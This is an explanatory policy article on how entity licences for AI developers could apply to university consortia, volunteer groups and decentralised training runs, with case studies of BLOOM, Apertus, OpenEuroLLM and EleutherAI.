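# Licensing AI developers without a clear corporate form: university consortia, volunteer projects and training over the internet

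## What a developer licence requires of its holder

An entity licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is a permission that an organisation or person must hold before developing certain AI models, and that a government can withdraw. The holder, or licensee, is responsible for meeting its conditions. Proposals for such licences are usually designed for a company that trains its model in its own data centre, employs the people who design it and keeps the finished model on its own machines. To stop the work, a regulator can write to the company's registered office and, if the company ignores the letter, summon its directors, freeze its bank accounts or visit its building.

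Some models come from groups that are much harder for a regulator to identify or hold responsible than a company. In some internet projects, strangers in several countries lend computing power to a shared training run, and the organisers may know each contributor only by a network identifier such as a cryptographic key. A recent example is Covenant-72B, a language model from a project that anyone with suitable hardware could join. University consortia and volunteer groups fall between companies and projects with anonymous contributors. They have names and websites but sometimes no legal existence apart from their members.

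### Training runs, weights and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. During training, computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process over billions or trillions of tokens. The trained weights are saved as a set of files, and anyone who has all the files and enough hardware can run the model. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

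Nobody can reliably tell before training how capable a model will be, so many proposals use the amount of computation, or compute, as a stand-in. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the model takes about four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times as much.

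*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, describes practical advantages of such a compute threshold. A developer can work out whether the threshold applies before training begins, and a project that can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. The paper puts the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million or more.

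The formula describes one uninterrupted pass through the data, but real runs crash and restart. Developers also use compute to generate artificial training text and for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves and reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list these as open questions of definition and cite industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of total compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving recomputation and discarded branches out of the count would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from a regulator. In a pooled run, somebody would also have to add up the work done on machines the organisers do not own.

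### One party or many, one site or many

Training on scattered machines used to be impractical because of the time they spent exchanging data. In the usual arrangement, each group of processors trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text, and the groups then average their changes. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch of text takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, so processors that exchange after every batch do useful work only 6.25 percent of the time. DiLoCo (Distributed Low Communication) and similar methods let each copy train alone for up to 500 batches, about 33 minutes in this example, which raises the figure above 97 percent.

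The saving helps a large company with several data centres as much as it helps a community of volunteers, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate words for the two. Distributed training runs across distant sites under one coordinating organisation. Decentralised training uses computing power from a community of contributors and has no central coordinator. They also place models on a grid:

| | One site | Many sites |
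|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | hypothetical, no example given | INTELLECT-1 |

The top row is easy for a licensing authority, since OpenAI is the same company whether it uses one data centre or five. The bottom row needs more care because the grid counts the parties that supply computers, whereas the definition of decentralised training depends on whether anybody coordinates them. Training can have many suppliers and still be coordinated, as with INTELLECT-1, which had many contributors and a company, Prime Intellect, behind it. Kryś and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised.

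A training network can still have a centre. A single server may merge everyone's updates, or an organisation may assign work to the machines, monitor them and manage resources. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. New machines would join without anyone's approval, other machines would check their work by cryptographic proof, and if one failed, the rest would reorganise and carry on. A regulator looking for a licensee therefore learns more from finding out who merges the updates and who assigns the work than from counting contributors.

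### Licences, registration and liability

Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until whoever wants to pursue it has proven otherwise. This formulation comes from the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024). *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes licences, which determine who may carry out an activity, from ordinary safety standards, which govern how people carry it out.

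Anderljung and colleagues considered licences at two stages. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval of a drug, which a manufacturer must test before selling. A licence to develop would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers often use models internally first. They compared the development licence with American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, and thought licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities. A developer might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. These duties require someone who controls access to the models and keeps the records.

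Registration would require less of developers than a licence. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a scheme she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers who want to deploy an advanced model in a country would tell its government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so a government could halt its deployment by suspending the registration. This is close to a revocable licence to deploy, but it would not restrict training. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check open-weight models that they download and use only internally, which is how many volunteer-made models would reach their users.

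Notification is even lighter, because the developer informs an authority of a run and carries on without waiting for an answer. Liability begins only after harm, when a court orders compensation. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on money being able to repair the harm afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe. Liability also requires a defendant who can pay.

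A government can give itself the power to stop AI development without requiring licences. The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that rules of this kind were still on the agenda for the incoming Congress in mid-November 2026. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is already preventing releases of the most advanced (frontier) models on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, American developers already need something like permission to release these models, without published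 conditions for getting it.

The American proposal closest to an entity licence is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal released as a framework on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company". A group without a board or executives could not meet these conditions.

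### The five questions

Whether a licence would have any grip on a particular project comes down to five questions.

1. Who in law could hold the licence? The holder must be able to apply for it, take on duties and answer in court. A company or a university can. A group of volunteers on a chat server may not be able to as a group, although each member is a person whom the law can reach.

2. Who decides on the design, the data, the start and the stop? In a company one chain of command settles all four. In a pooled run one team may write the code and another choose the data, while contributors decide only when to switch their own machines on and off. A licensee who controls none of this can promise very little.

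3. Would an order to that person stop the run, or the release? An order to a company's management would normally do both. In a peer-to-peer network an order to one contributor removes one contributor. And if several participants already hold complete copies of the weights, an order to the coordinator (whoever designs the run, admits contributors or operates its central services) does not keep those copies private.

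4. Which state could issue the order and enforce it? The coordinator, the contributors and the servers may each be in a different country. Anderljung and colleagues worried about companies moving to laxer jurisdictions, and suggested attaching the rules to the models that people in a country can use, since companies want to keep their customers there. Hadfield relies on market access for the same purpose. A project that gives its model away has no sales to lose.

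5. What does revocation achieve once the weights are public? It can forbid the licensee's next run, but it cannot recall the files. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by holding back open release until it looked safe. Some leverage does survive publication. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, mostly in big clusters and beyond most people's means. That leverage is over whoever operates the hardware, who need not be the developer.

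### The case for regulating the organisation

Anderljung and colleagues left open whether to license a developer or an activity, noting in a footnote that either is possible. They suggested a blanket exemption for models below a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, partly to avoid overburdening "small and academic developers", whose models they expected to add very little to overall risk. Because the exemption depends on the model, a university that crossed the threshold would get no exemption for being a university. The white paper also considers that one developer could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it past that point. To address this, it suggests minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the threshold.

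Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that regulators should supervise the whole organisation rather than individual models. They say compute thresholds go out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Other risks don't come from any single model. A developer may let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has that knowledge, and the risk comes from using the two together. Regulators who supervise the organisation can examine all of this, and they don't have to argue over when an altered model counts as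 a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI development to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug mostly stays the same after it leaves the factory.

The argument is persuasive for a firm with staff, secrets and several models in progress, but weaker for organisations with less of each. A project that publishes its code, data and weights has few secrets to protect, and a group formed for a single training run has no other activities to supervise. The argument still applies to sabotage by insiders, which is harder to prevent when nobody knows who the contributors are.

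Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They intend this to spare start-ups and smaller technology companies. They make no separate provision for non-commercial developers, so the trigger would cover a charity that spends more than this amount but not a volunteer group that spends less. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes a similar approach in a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Jayapal's charter sets no such minimum for companies.

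A spending test also depends on identifying who spent the money. In a pooled run, each contributor may pay for its own hardware and electricity, so no single account shows the large total. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider companies that split their budgets among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, and they propose using existing doctrines such as veil-piercing, by which a court looks behind a company to the people who control it. Those doctrines help when one controller hides behind several entities, but strangers who pool their machines may have no common controller and may not be trying to evade the threshold.

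Ball and Ramakrishnan concede another gap. A regime for the biggest spenders would miss highly dangerous capabilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have no "very good answer" on how to regulate those models. A second regime could cover their developers if they were a manageable number of firms, but the two doubt that the number would stay manageable. Strict rules on using or possessing powerful models are another option, but the two think such rules would pose a serious risk to personal liberty and doubt that they would work without intensive coordination between states.

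## University consortia: BLOOM, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

A university would be a convenient licensee because it is a legal entity with a rector and a budget, and it cannot easily move abroad. But training a large model takes more hardware than most universities own, so academics usually do it in groups and on public supercomputers. Each institution in such a group could hold an entity licence, but it is much less certain that any one of them controls the training run.

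### BLOOM

BigScience, an open research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. The model is modest by today's standards, but BigScience is still an awkward case for a licensing authority because it had over a thousand participants and no legal entity. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace the project to talks among three people. Thomas Wolf came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Stéphane Requena came from GENCI, the French agency that provides public supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée from IDRIS, a computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS. BigScience later trained BLOOM on IDRIS's Jean Zay supercomputer.

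*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released. Once the group had passed 200 people, the organisers chose the form of a year-long research workshop, which BigScience describes in its short history as inclusive and flexible. One speaker in a GENCI press release calls BigScience a "consortium", a word that would normally imply an agreement between institutions. Participants did consider legal form, at least for their data. BigScience slides about a planned organisation to look after datasets include the question of who would take on liability, and list a trust, a non-profit and a limited liability company among the possible forms.

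The computing time came from GENCI. In February 2021, Hugging Face's science team and French academic and industrial researchers prepared the application, which asked for five million hours. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* values the grant at about €3 million. Le Scao and colleagues describe BigScience as the recipient, but a workshop without legal personality cannot sign for a grant, so a person or a member institution must have signed. A regulator could sensibly contact that signatory first.

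More than half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees worked out how to train BLOOM and ran the training to the end, according to the company's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The training ran on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months. Hugging Face also paid for all the infrastructure apart from the time on Jean Zay. Engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA helped with the software, IDRIS and GENCI staff looked after the machine, and volunteers also took part. Participation did not always make the employer a party to the project, since PaddleNLP's copy of the model card describes every collaborator as either a volunteer or someone with an agreement with their employer.

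Accounts differ on who coordinated BLOOM's development. CNRS News and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) name Hugging Face, and GENCI (2022) says the company "orchestrated" the project. Le Scao and colleagues name BigScience. A regulator would get further by contacting Hugging Face, because the company can receive a letter and act on it.

Control of the design was spread more widely. Akiki and colleagues describe 30 working groups and a consensus rule that required each group to address the concerns of everyone with relevant expertise or a direct stake before moving on. According to BigScience's description of its committees, Wolf was the general chair and a scientific steering committee of around 260 people had a purely advisory role. But the committee representing the public supercomputer could veto, by a two-thirds majority, any decision about how the project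 used the machine or what data passed through it.

The participants also released the weights in their collective name. The copyright licence that BigScience (2022) wrote for BLOOM is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". Each contributor grants the user irrevocable rights and disclaims nearly all liability, and the user agrees to avoid a list of prohibited uses. RAIL Initiative, which deals with licences of this type, says that BigScience governs this one through two of its working groups. It is less clear who could enforce the licence. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post on a closely related licence, notes that by default only the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, and that the owner could be the original contributors or later developers. BigScience (2022) gives a Google Groups address as the contact on the model card.

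BigScience could not have held an entity licence, although Hugging Face or CNRS could have. Hugging Face could have recalled its engineers or closed the company chat service where most of the project's discussion took place. CNRS could have ended the run, since all the processors were in one supercomputer south of Paris. France could therefore have stopped the training without help from the other 37 countries involved.

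Stopping the spread of the weights would have been harder. The files took up 329 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so an order late in training would have left the authorities unsure who already had a copy. After publication, the weights could not be recalled. BigScience did reserve a right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", but it had no way to remotely disable copies on other people's computers. Hugging Face could at most have deleted its own copy and shut down the online service through which people without suitable hardware used the model.

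### Apertus

Apertus has a much clearer centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. The team used up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, the research supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

The group signs as "Project Apertus" and publishes its models and code under the label swiss-ai, neither of which names a university. According to the affiliations on the title page, all three project leads work at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, or at its sister institute, ETH Zurich. Of the 17 core team members, 11 work at EPFL alone, three at ETH Zurich alone and three at both. Five other Swiss universities and an Austrian institute supplied further contributors, CSCS supplied engineers and advisers, and two more advisers came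 from the law firm Vischer.

The Apertus team did a good deal of compliance work that no licence required. They removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older copies of the web as well. They filtered out personal information and toxic text. They also trained with a variant of the "Goldfish" objective, which excludes some tokens from the training loss to keep the model from memorising passages word for word. The aim was to satisfy the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and similar rules. A developer licence would also require measures such as protection against theft and an incident register, and one of the institutes would have to sign for these. The team leaves part of the safety work to users, advising them to deploy Apertus only after extensive alignment for their own purpose and additional testing.

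ETH Zurich is the obvious candidate for the licence because CSCS is one of its units. An order to ETH Zurich would stop the machine, whereas an order to EPFL alone would remove most of the core team but leave the machine running. Both institutes are public bodies with legal personality, so the Swiss authorities could enforce either order. Switzerland is not in the EU, so the EU could only set conditions for supplying the model on its own territory.

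Revocation would come too late here as well. The team published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the training code and the scripts that reproduce the training data. Another group with enough hardware could repeat the run or continue it from a saved checkpoint.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM divides similar work among many more institutions. Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models* counted 20 at the launch in February 2025: 11 universities, five companies and four computing centres. The partner list from ÚFAL, the linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, names the university as coordinator. Slator says the company AMD Silo AI coordinates alongside it.

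OpenEuroLLM has three years of funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, starting on 1 February 2025. Charles University says industry and national bodies, including the Czech education ministry, pay part of the cost. Hajič (2025), the project's coordinator, gives co-funding rates of 25 and 50 percent in his slides, *OpenEuroLLM*. He puts the combined total for three projects (OpenEuroLLM, a sister project and a coordinating project) at about €80 million, plus supercomputer time.

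A partner in an EU project has duties under two agreements. The European Commission's standard grant agreement makes the partners jointly responsible for the technical work, and if one drops out, the others must ensure that its part gets done. The coordinator deals with the Commission, submits the reports and distributes the money. The partners also sign a consortium agreement covering internal decisions, ownership of results and liability to one another. Neither the coordinator's role nor joint responsibility lets Charles University direct another partner's staff or computers. Joint responsibility could even undermine a licensing order, because if one partner stops work, the others must still complete what was promised.

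OpenEuroLLM has progressed more slowly than Apertus. After the first year, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the partners, quoted Hajič as saying he was proud that the project had met its goals, but that it was still short of compute for the final models. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal 2026) reports that the first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 3 December 2026. That was 22 months into a project that ends in January 2028.

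OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a model with 9 billion parameters, which the consortium trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer at the Italian centre CINECA. The model only continues text, and has no conversational training, no safety filtering and no tendency to refuse. The consortium planned to release a further-trained version within weeks.

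The "OpenEuroLLM consortium" claims sole responsibility for the contents of its website, and the copyright. But a consortium under an EU grant is normally a set of contracts with no legal personality, so a developer's licence would have to go to Charles University, to another partner or to all of them. CINECA could have halted the Prelude run at once, but a Czech authority would have had to write to Charles University, which would then have had to ask CINECA. The project's next run may use a machine in yet another country. An EU-wide licensing authority would avoid much of this correspondence, but it could not recover Prelude, which the consortium has published under Apache 2.0, a copyright licence that permits almost any use, along with the code, checkpoints and training logs.

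### Three ways to license a consortium

A licensing authority could issue the licence to a lead partner, to all the partners jointly, or to a legal body the partners create to hold it.

| Licensee | Who can stop the run | Who pays a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | The lead, if it runs the computer or employs the key engineers; otherwise it has to ask | The lead, which may reclaim some of the money under the consortium agreement |
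| All partners jointly | Whichever partner runs the computer, on an order sent directly to it | Any partner for the full amount, with a claim against the others afterwards |
| New legal body | The new body, if the partners have given it the computer or the staff | The new body, up to what it owns |

Licensing the lead partner fits the way European funders already work. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model of more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). But the lead partner could be penalised for its partners' failures. Charles University, for example, could lose its licence because engineers in another country had left a checkpoint unprotected. Cautious universities might then decline to lead, and the role would go to the member with the least to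 lose.

A regulator can reduce the risk by issuing the licence only to a lead organisation that has a written right to halt the training run. That right would be more useful to the regulator than the title of coordinator. This would be easy for Apertus because ETH Zurich owns the centre that runs the machine. Charles University would need a contract with every computing centre that OpenEuroLLM uses, and Hugging Face would have needed one with GENCI or CNRS.

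A joint licence lets the regulator deal directly with the partner that can shut the system down, even when the lead partner cannot. It is also fairer to a lead that did nothing wrong, but less fair to the other partners. Joint liability usually lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any party that can pay, so a university that contributed only a language test could have to pay for a security failure at a supercomputing centre. Revoking the licence would be unfair in the same way, because one partner's breach would stop the work of 19 others. An authority could limit the joint licence to the partners that handle the weights or run the training. In BigScience, a joint licence would have made sense for Hugging Face and CNRS, but for hardly any of the 1,200 individuals.

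Creating a new legal body would give the regulator a single, permanent organisation to license. The EU has a legal form for shared scientific facilities, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), which has legal personality in every member state. Universities cannot set one up by themselves, because the 2009 EU regulation that created the form limits membership to states and intergovernmental organisations and requires the Commission to approve the application. An ERIC therefore suits a telescope that will operate for decades better than a model that takes a few months to train. The European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a similar form for digital projects, and OpenEuroLLM already has one among its partners, the Alliance for Language Technologies EDIC, which has its seat in France. An ordinary foundation or company under national law would be quicker to create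 than either.

Whatever its legal form, the new body could be a shell. If the universities keep the engineers and the computing centre keeps the computer, an order to the new body would not stop their work. A fine may also be ineffective, because the 2009 regulation limits the members' liability for an ERIC's debts to their contributions, unless they agree to more. Before issuing a licence, a licensing authority would have to require the body to have its own staff, control of the computer, and insurance or reserves, which would make it much like a company.

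The lead-partner licence, with a written right to halt the training run, looks like the best default for groups the size of Apertus or OpenEuroLLM. It requires no new institution and leaves the minor partners alone. Its weak point is the penalty, because a public university would pay a fine with public money meant for teaching and research. The threat of losing access to the supercomputer might worry the researchers more than a fine.

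### Academic freedom and administrative cost

Researchers could object to all of these arrangements on principle. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research. A developer licence lets a government forbid an experiment in advance, and a government might use that power against work that is embarrassing rather than dangerous. To keep its licence, a university must also be able to halt a professor's training run, although universities normally stay out of their professors' research deliberately.

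Defenders of licensing can answer that universities already seek approval before they test drugs on people or work with dangerous pathogens. BigScience also needed GENCI to grant it computing time, and a committee could veto the use of that time. But the committee judged only the use of one public machine, and BigScience could have looked for another, whereas a licence would apply wherever the researchers went. Published criteria, scientific reviewers and a right of appeal would address much of the worry about political misuse.

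They would not settle the conflict over openness. Akiki and colleagues explain that BigScience began partly because companies were training large models in private, with no oversight by the wider research community. Apertus and Prelude have a similar purpose, and their makers publish nearly everything so that outsiders can audit the work and build on it. But a project that publishes its weights cannot later withdraw them, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to keep that ability for the most dangerous models. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, its university origin would not make publication safer, and the case for an exception would be weak. A model like Prelude poses no comparable danger that would justify the scientific loss of withholding it.

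A more ordinary complaint is that licensing would take time and work. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a risk assessment before each new training run. BigScience would have needed one even for the 104-billion-parameter model that it spent several months on and that failed. Its working groups decided by consensus, and its computing time was available only for a limited period, so the project could have lost much of its allocation if a regulator had taken three months to approve a run. A company can start later, but an academic group may have to apply for computing time again, and OpenEuroLLM's difficulty in finding compute for its final models suggests that the application might fail.

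The main reply is that a licence need not apply to models of this size. At six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues would exempt developers below 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixteen times as much. Some of the administration also exists already, since EU projects report to the Commission and supercomputing centres track who uses their machines. The exemption may not last for every consortium. A 400-billion-parameter model of the kind EUROPA plans would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if trained on as much text as Apertus, and a group working at that scale would have to include the cost of compliance in its grant application.

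## EleutherAI, a volunteer group that became a non-profit

EleutherAI trained some of the largest open-weight language models of 2021 and 2022 before it was a legal entity. It incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023, so the five questions have different answers before and after that date.

### A chat server with borrowed computers

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. They wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to The Decoder, only selected researchers could use GPT-3. In its retrospective on the first year, EleutherAI calls itself a hobby project whose members did not expect to get very far. One member recalls that most of them had never met or went by pseudonyms.

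In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe how the group worked shortly before it incorporated. Anyone could join the server. There was no formal membership, so people belonged if they said they did. A member with an idea often ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing power. Volunteers sometimes lost interest or never delivered what they had promised.

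The first computers came from Google, whose TPU Research Cloud lends researchers its AI chips (TPUs). Leahy still had access from an earlier project. Google could be very informal about giving such access. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a computer science student in Munich recounts that whenever he ran short of compute, he mentioned it to the Google team, and they usually gave him what he asked for.

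GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, came out of this arrangement in June 2021. Komatsuzaki writes that he proposed and planned the project, while Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments. Training took about five weeks on Google's TPUs. Komatsuzaki thanks EleutherAI only for "general assistance", and the model card on Hugging Face lists him and Wang as the people to cite. But Wang announced the weights on EleutherAI's server, the card belongs to EleutherAI's account, and InfoQ (2021) credited the release to a team from EleutherAI. A regulator could have treated either the group or the two men as the developer, but only the two men could have replied to a letter from it. Google's role was unclear even to people who followed the field closely. Jack Clark wondered in an issue of his newsletter Import AI, *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021), who at Google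 was supplying the compute and what they thought of the project.

In January 2021, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, for training a larger model. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would provide the processors, and EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, distil the model (make a smaller version that is cheaper to run) and publish the weights.

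The group trained the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, on twelve servers with eight processors each. The paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists who did what, with Black as lead developer and overall point person and Stella Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. The group made decisions casually. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI recounts that the team started the run after final checks "without any dissenting responses". They had not set aside enough storage for the checkpoints, so they planned to move files by hand, forgot more than once, and crashed the run.

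The team had expected to stop after one pass through their data, about 300 billion tokens, but the model was still improving, so they kept training until late January 2022. If a licensing authority had approved the shorter run, it would have had to decide on the extension while the processors sat idle. It would also have had trouble establishing how long the run was, because the retrospective gives 400 billion tokens, while the settings in the paper (150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens) come to 472 billion.

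EleutherAI published the weights on 9 February 2022. A week earlier, it had sent users to goose.ai, a new service from CoreWeave and Anlatan, where they could try the model.

### Incorporation

EleutherAI incorporated because its volunteers were leaving. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an AI safety company that launched in March 2022. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with text-to-image experience. Leahy had found that people will not do boring work unless somebody pays them. Biderman came to a similar view, since the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. She spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit, with support from Stability AI. EleutherAI's stated reasons for incorporating all concern staff, money and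 organisation, not regulation.

When EleutherAI announced the new institute, it said more than twenty regular contributors were already doing research full-time. Biderman and two others would run the institute, donations and grants would fund it, and Leahy would sit on its board.

| | Volunteer group, 2020 to 2022 | Non-profit, since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hold the licence? | A named person such as Black, or the company lending the computers | The institute |
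| Who controls the run? | The project's leaders, though the lender can switch off the machines | The institute, for projects run by its staff |
| Would an order stop it? | Yes, if it went to Google or CoreWeave | Yes for staff and the institute's own computers, but volunteers could continue elsewhere |
| Which state could act? | The United States against the two lenders, other states against members living there | The state of incorporation, and any state where staff or computers are |
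| What would revocation achieve after release? | It could stop the next model | It could stop the next model and the funding for it |

An incorporated body normally has a registered address, where an official letter counts as delivered even if nobody opens it. The institute can have a bank account, which a court can freeze, and it can sign for computing time in its own name instead of relying on a founder's contacts. Its obligations also continue when its leaders change. Without an incorporated body, a licence for GPT-NeoX-20B would probably have gone to Black, who was setting up another organisation within two months of the release. When Leahy formally stepped down, he announced that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to his friends, whom a licensing authority would have wanted to approve.

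EleutherAI still has volunteers now that it is a non-profit. Its 15 full- and part-time staff work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and its Discord server does not strongly distinguish between them. The institute can tell its staff to stop working on a project, but it can only shut volunteers out of its own computers, and they could continue on someone else's. If a licence made the institute responsible for unreleased weights, it would have to track who could reach them, and perhaps close some of the channels it has promised to keep open.

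### If a licence had been compulsory

Training GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a two-thousandth of the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, so their scheme would not have covered EleutherAI. Under a much lower threshold, the group could have incorporated earlier, disbanded or found a sponsor. Which of these was most likely depends on when the threshold applied.

In July 2020 the founders had free chips and low expectations. Registering a non-profit is fairly cheap, but a developer licence would also require protection against theft and a register of incidents. The founders would have found it hard to do such dull work reliably, since they kept forgetting to empty a disk. Most would probably have given up or joined somebody else's project, and a few might have carried on under their pseudonyms without telling anyone.

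By January 2021 CoreWeave was a possible sponsor. It had the machines and knew what EleutherAI wanted to train. As licensee, though, it would have been responsible for volunteers it did not employ and in some cases could not name. It might have demanded control over the release, or decided that public thanks were not worth the risk. New York University, where Phang was a doctoral student, could have sponsored the group instead, but it would have had the same worry about the other volunteers.

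Biderman was already planning the non-profit by the middle of 2022, so a licence requirement then would only have made her set it up sooner. A requirement two years earlier would more likely have ended the project than turned it into a formal organisation.

A small group can take on a legal form without becoming much like a company. LAION, a volunteer group known for its huge collections of captioned images, is a registered association in Germany. Such an association needs written statutes, a board that represents it in court and normally at least seven members, and it becomes a legal person when a local court enters it in the register. When the photographer Robert Kneschke objected that LAION had copied one of his pictures, he could sue the association itself. The Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024.

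LAION's legal form did not make its work easier to observe. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that LAION had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a second, private one until the work was ready to publish. EleutherAI left the training log of GPT-NeoX-20B open to the public without announcing it, and as far as the team could tell, the first outsider to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. A regulator could have watched that training run live, even though it had no organisation to write to. It could have written to LAION, but would have had to ask what research was under way.

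### Before and after release

Until February 2022, several people and companies could have kept GPT-NeoX-20B private. CoreWeave could have switched off the servers, Black and Biderman could have held back the release, and the operators of goose.ai could have deleted their copy. All of them had dealt with EleutherAI directly, so a regulator who found one could have traced the others. Since publication, most copies have been held by people who have never had any contact with the group.

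GPT-J shows how little a developer can do once it has released a model. Its weights are under the Apache 2.0 copyright licence, according to the project notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. That licence is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, so EleutherAI could not withdraw its permission even if a government told it to. The full files total 61 gigabytes, and other accounts on Hugging Face carry copies. EleutherAI says people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times. The number of users must be smaller, because one person or program can download a model repeatedly, but nobody has a list of them.

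Revoking the developer's entity licence would not make any of these copies unlawful, because people who only run a model never needed a licence. To stop them, a state would need a separate law against possession or use, which Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a serious risk to personal liberty. Ordering Hugging Face to delete its copies would leave all the others in place, as with BLOOM.

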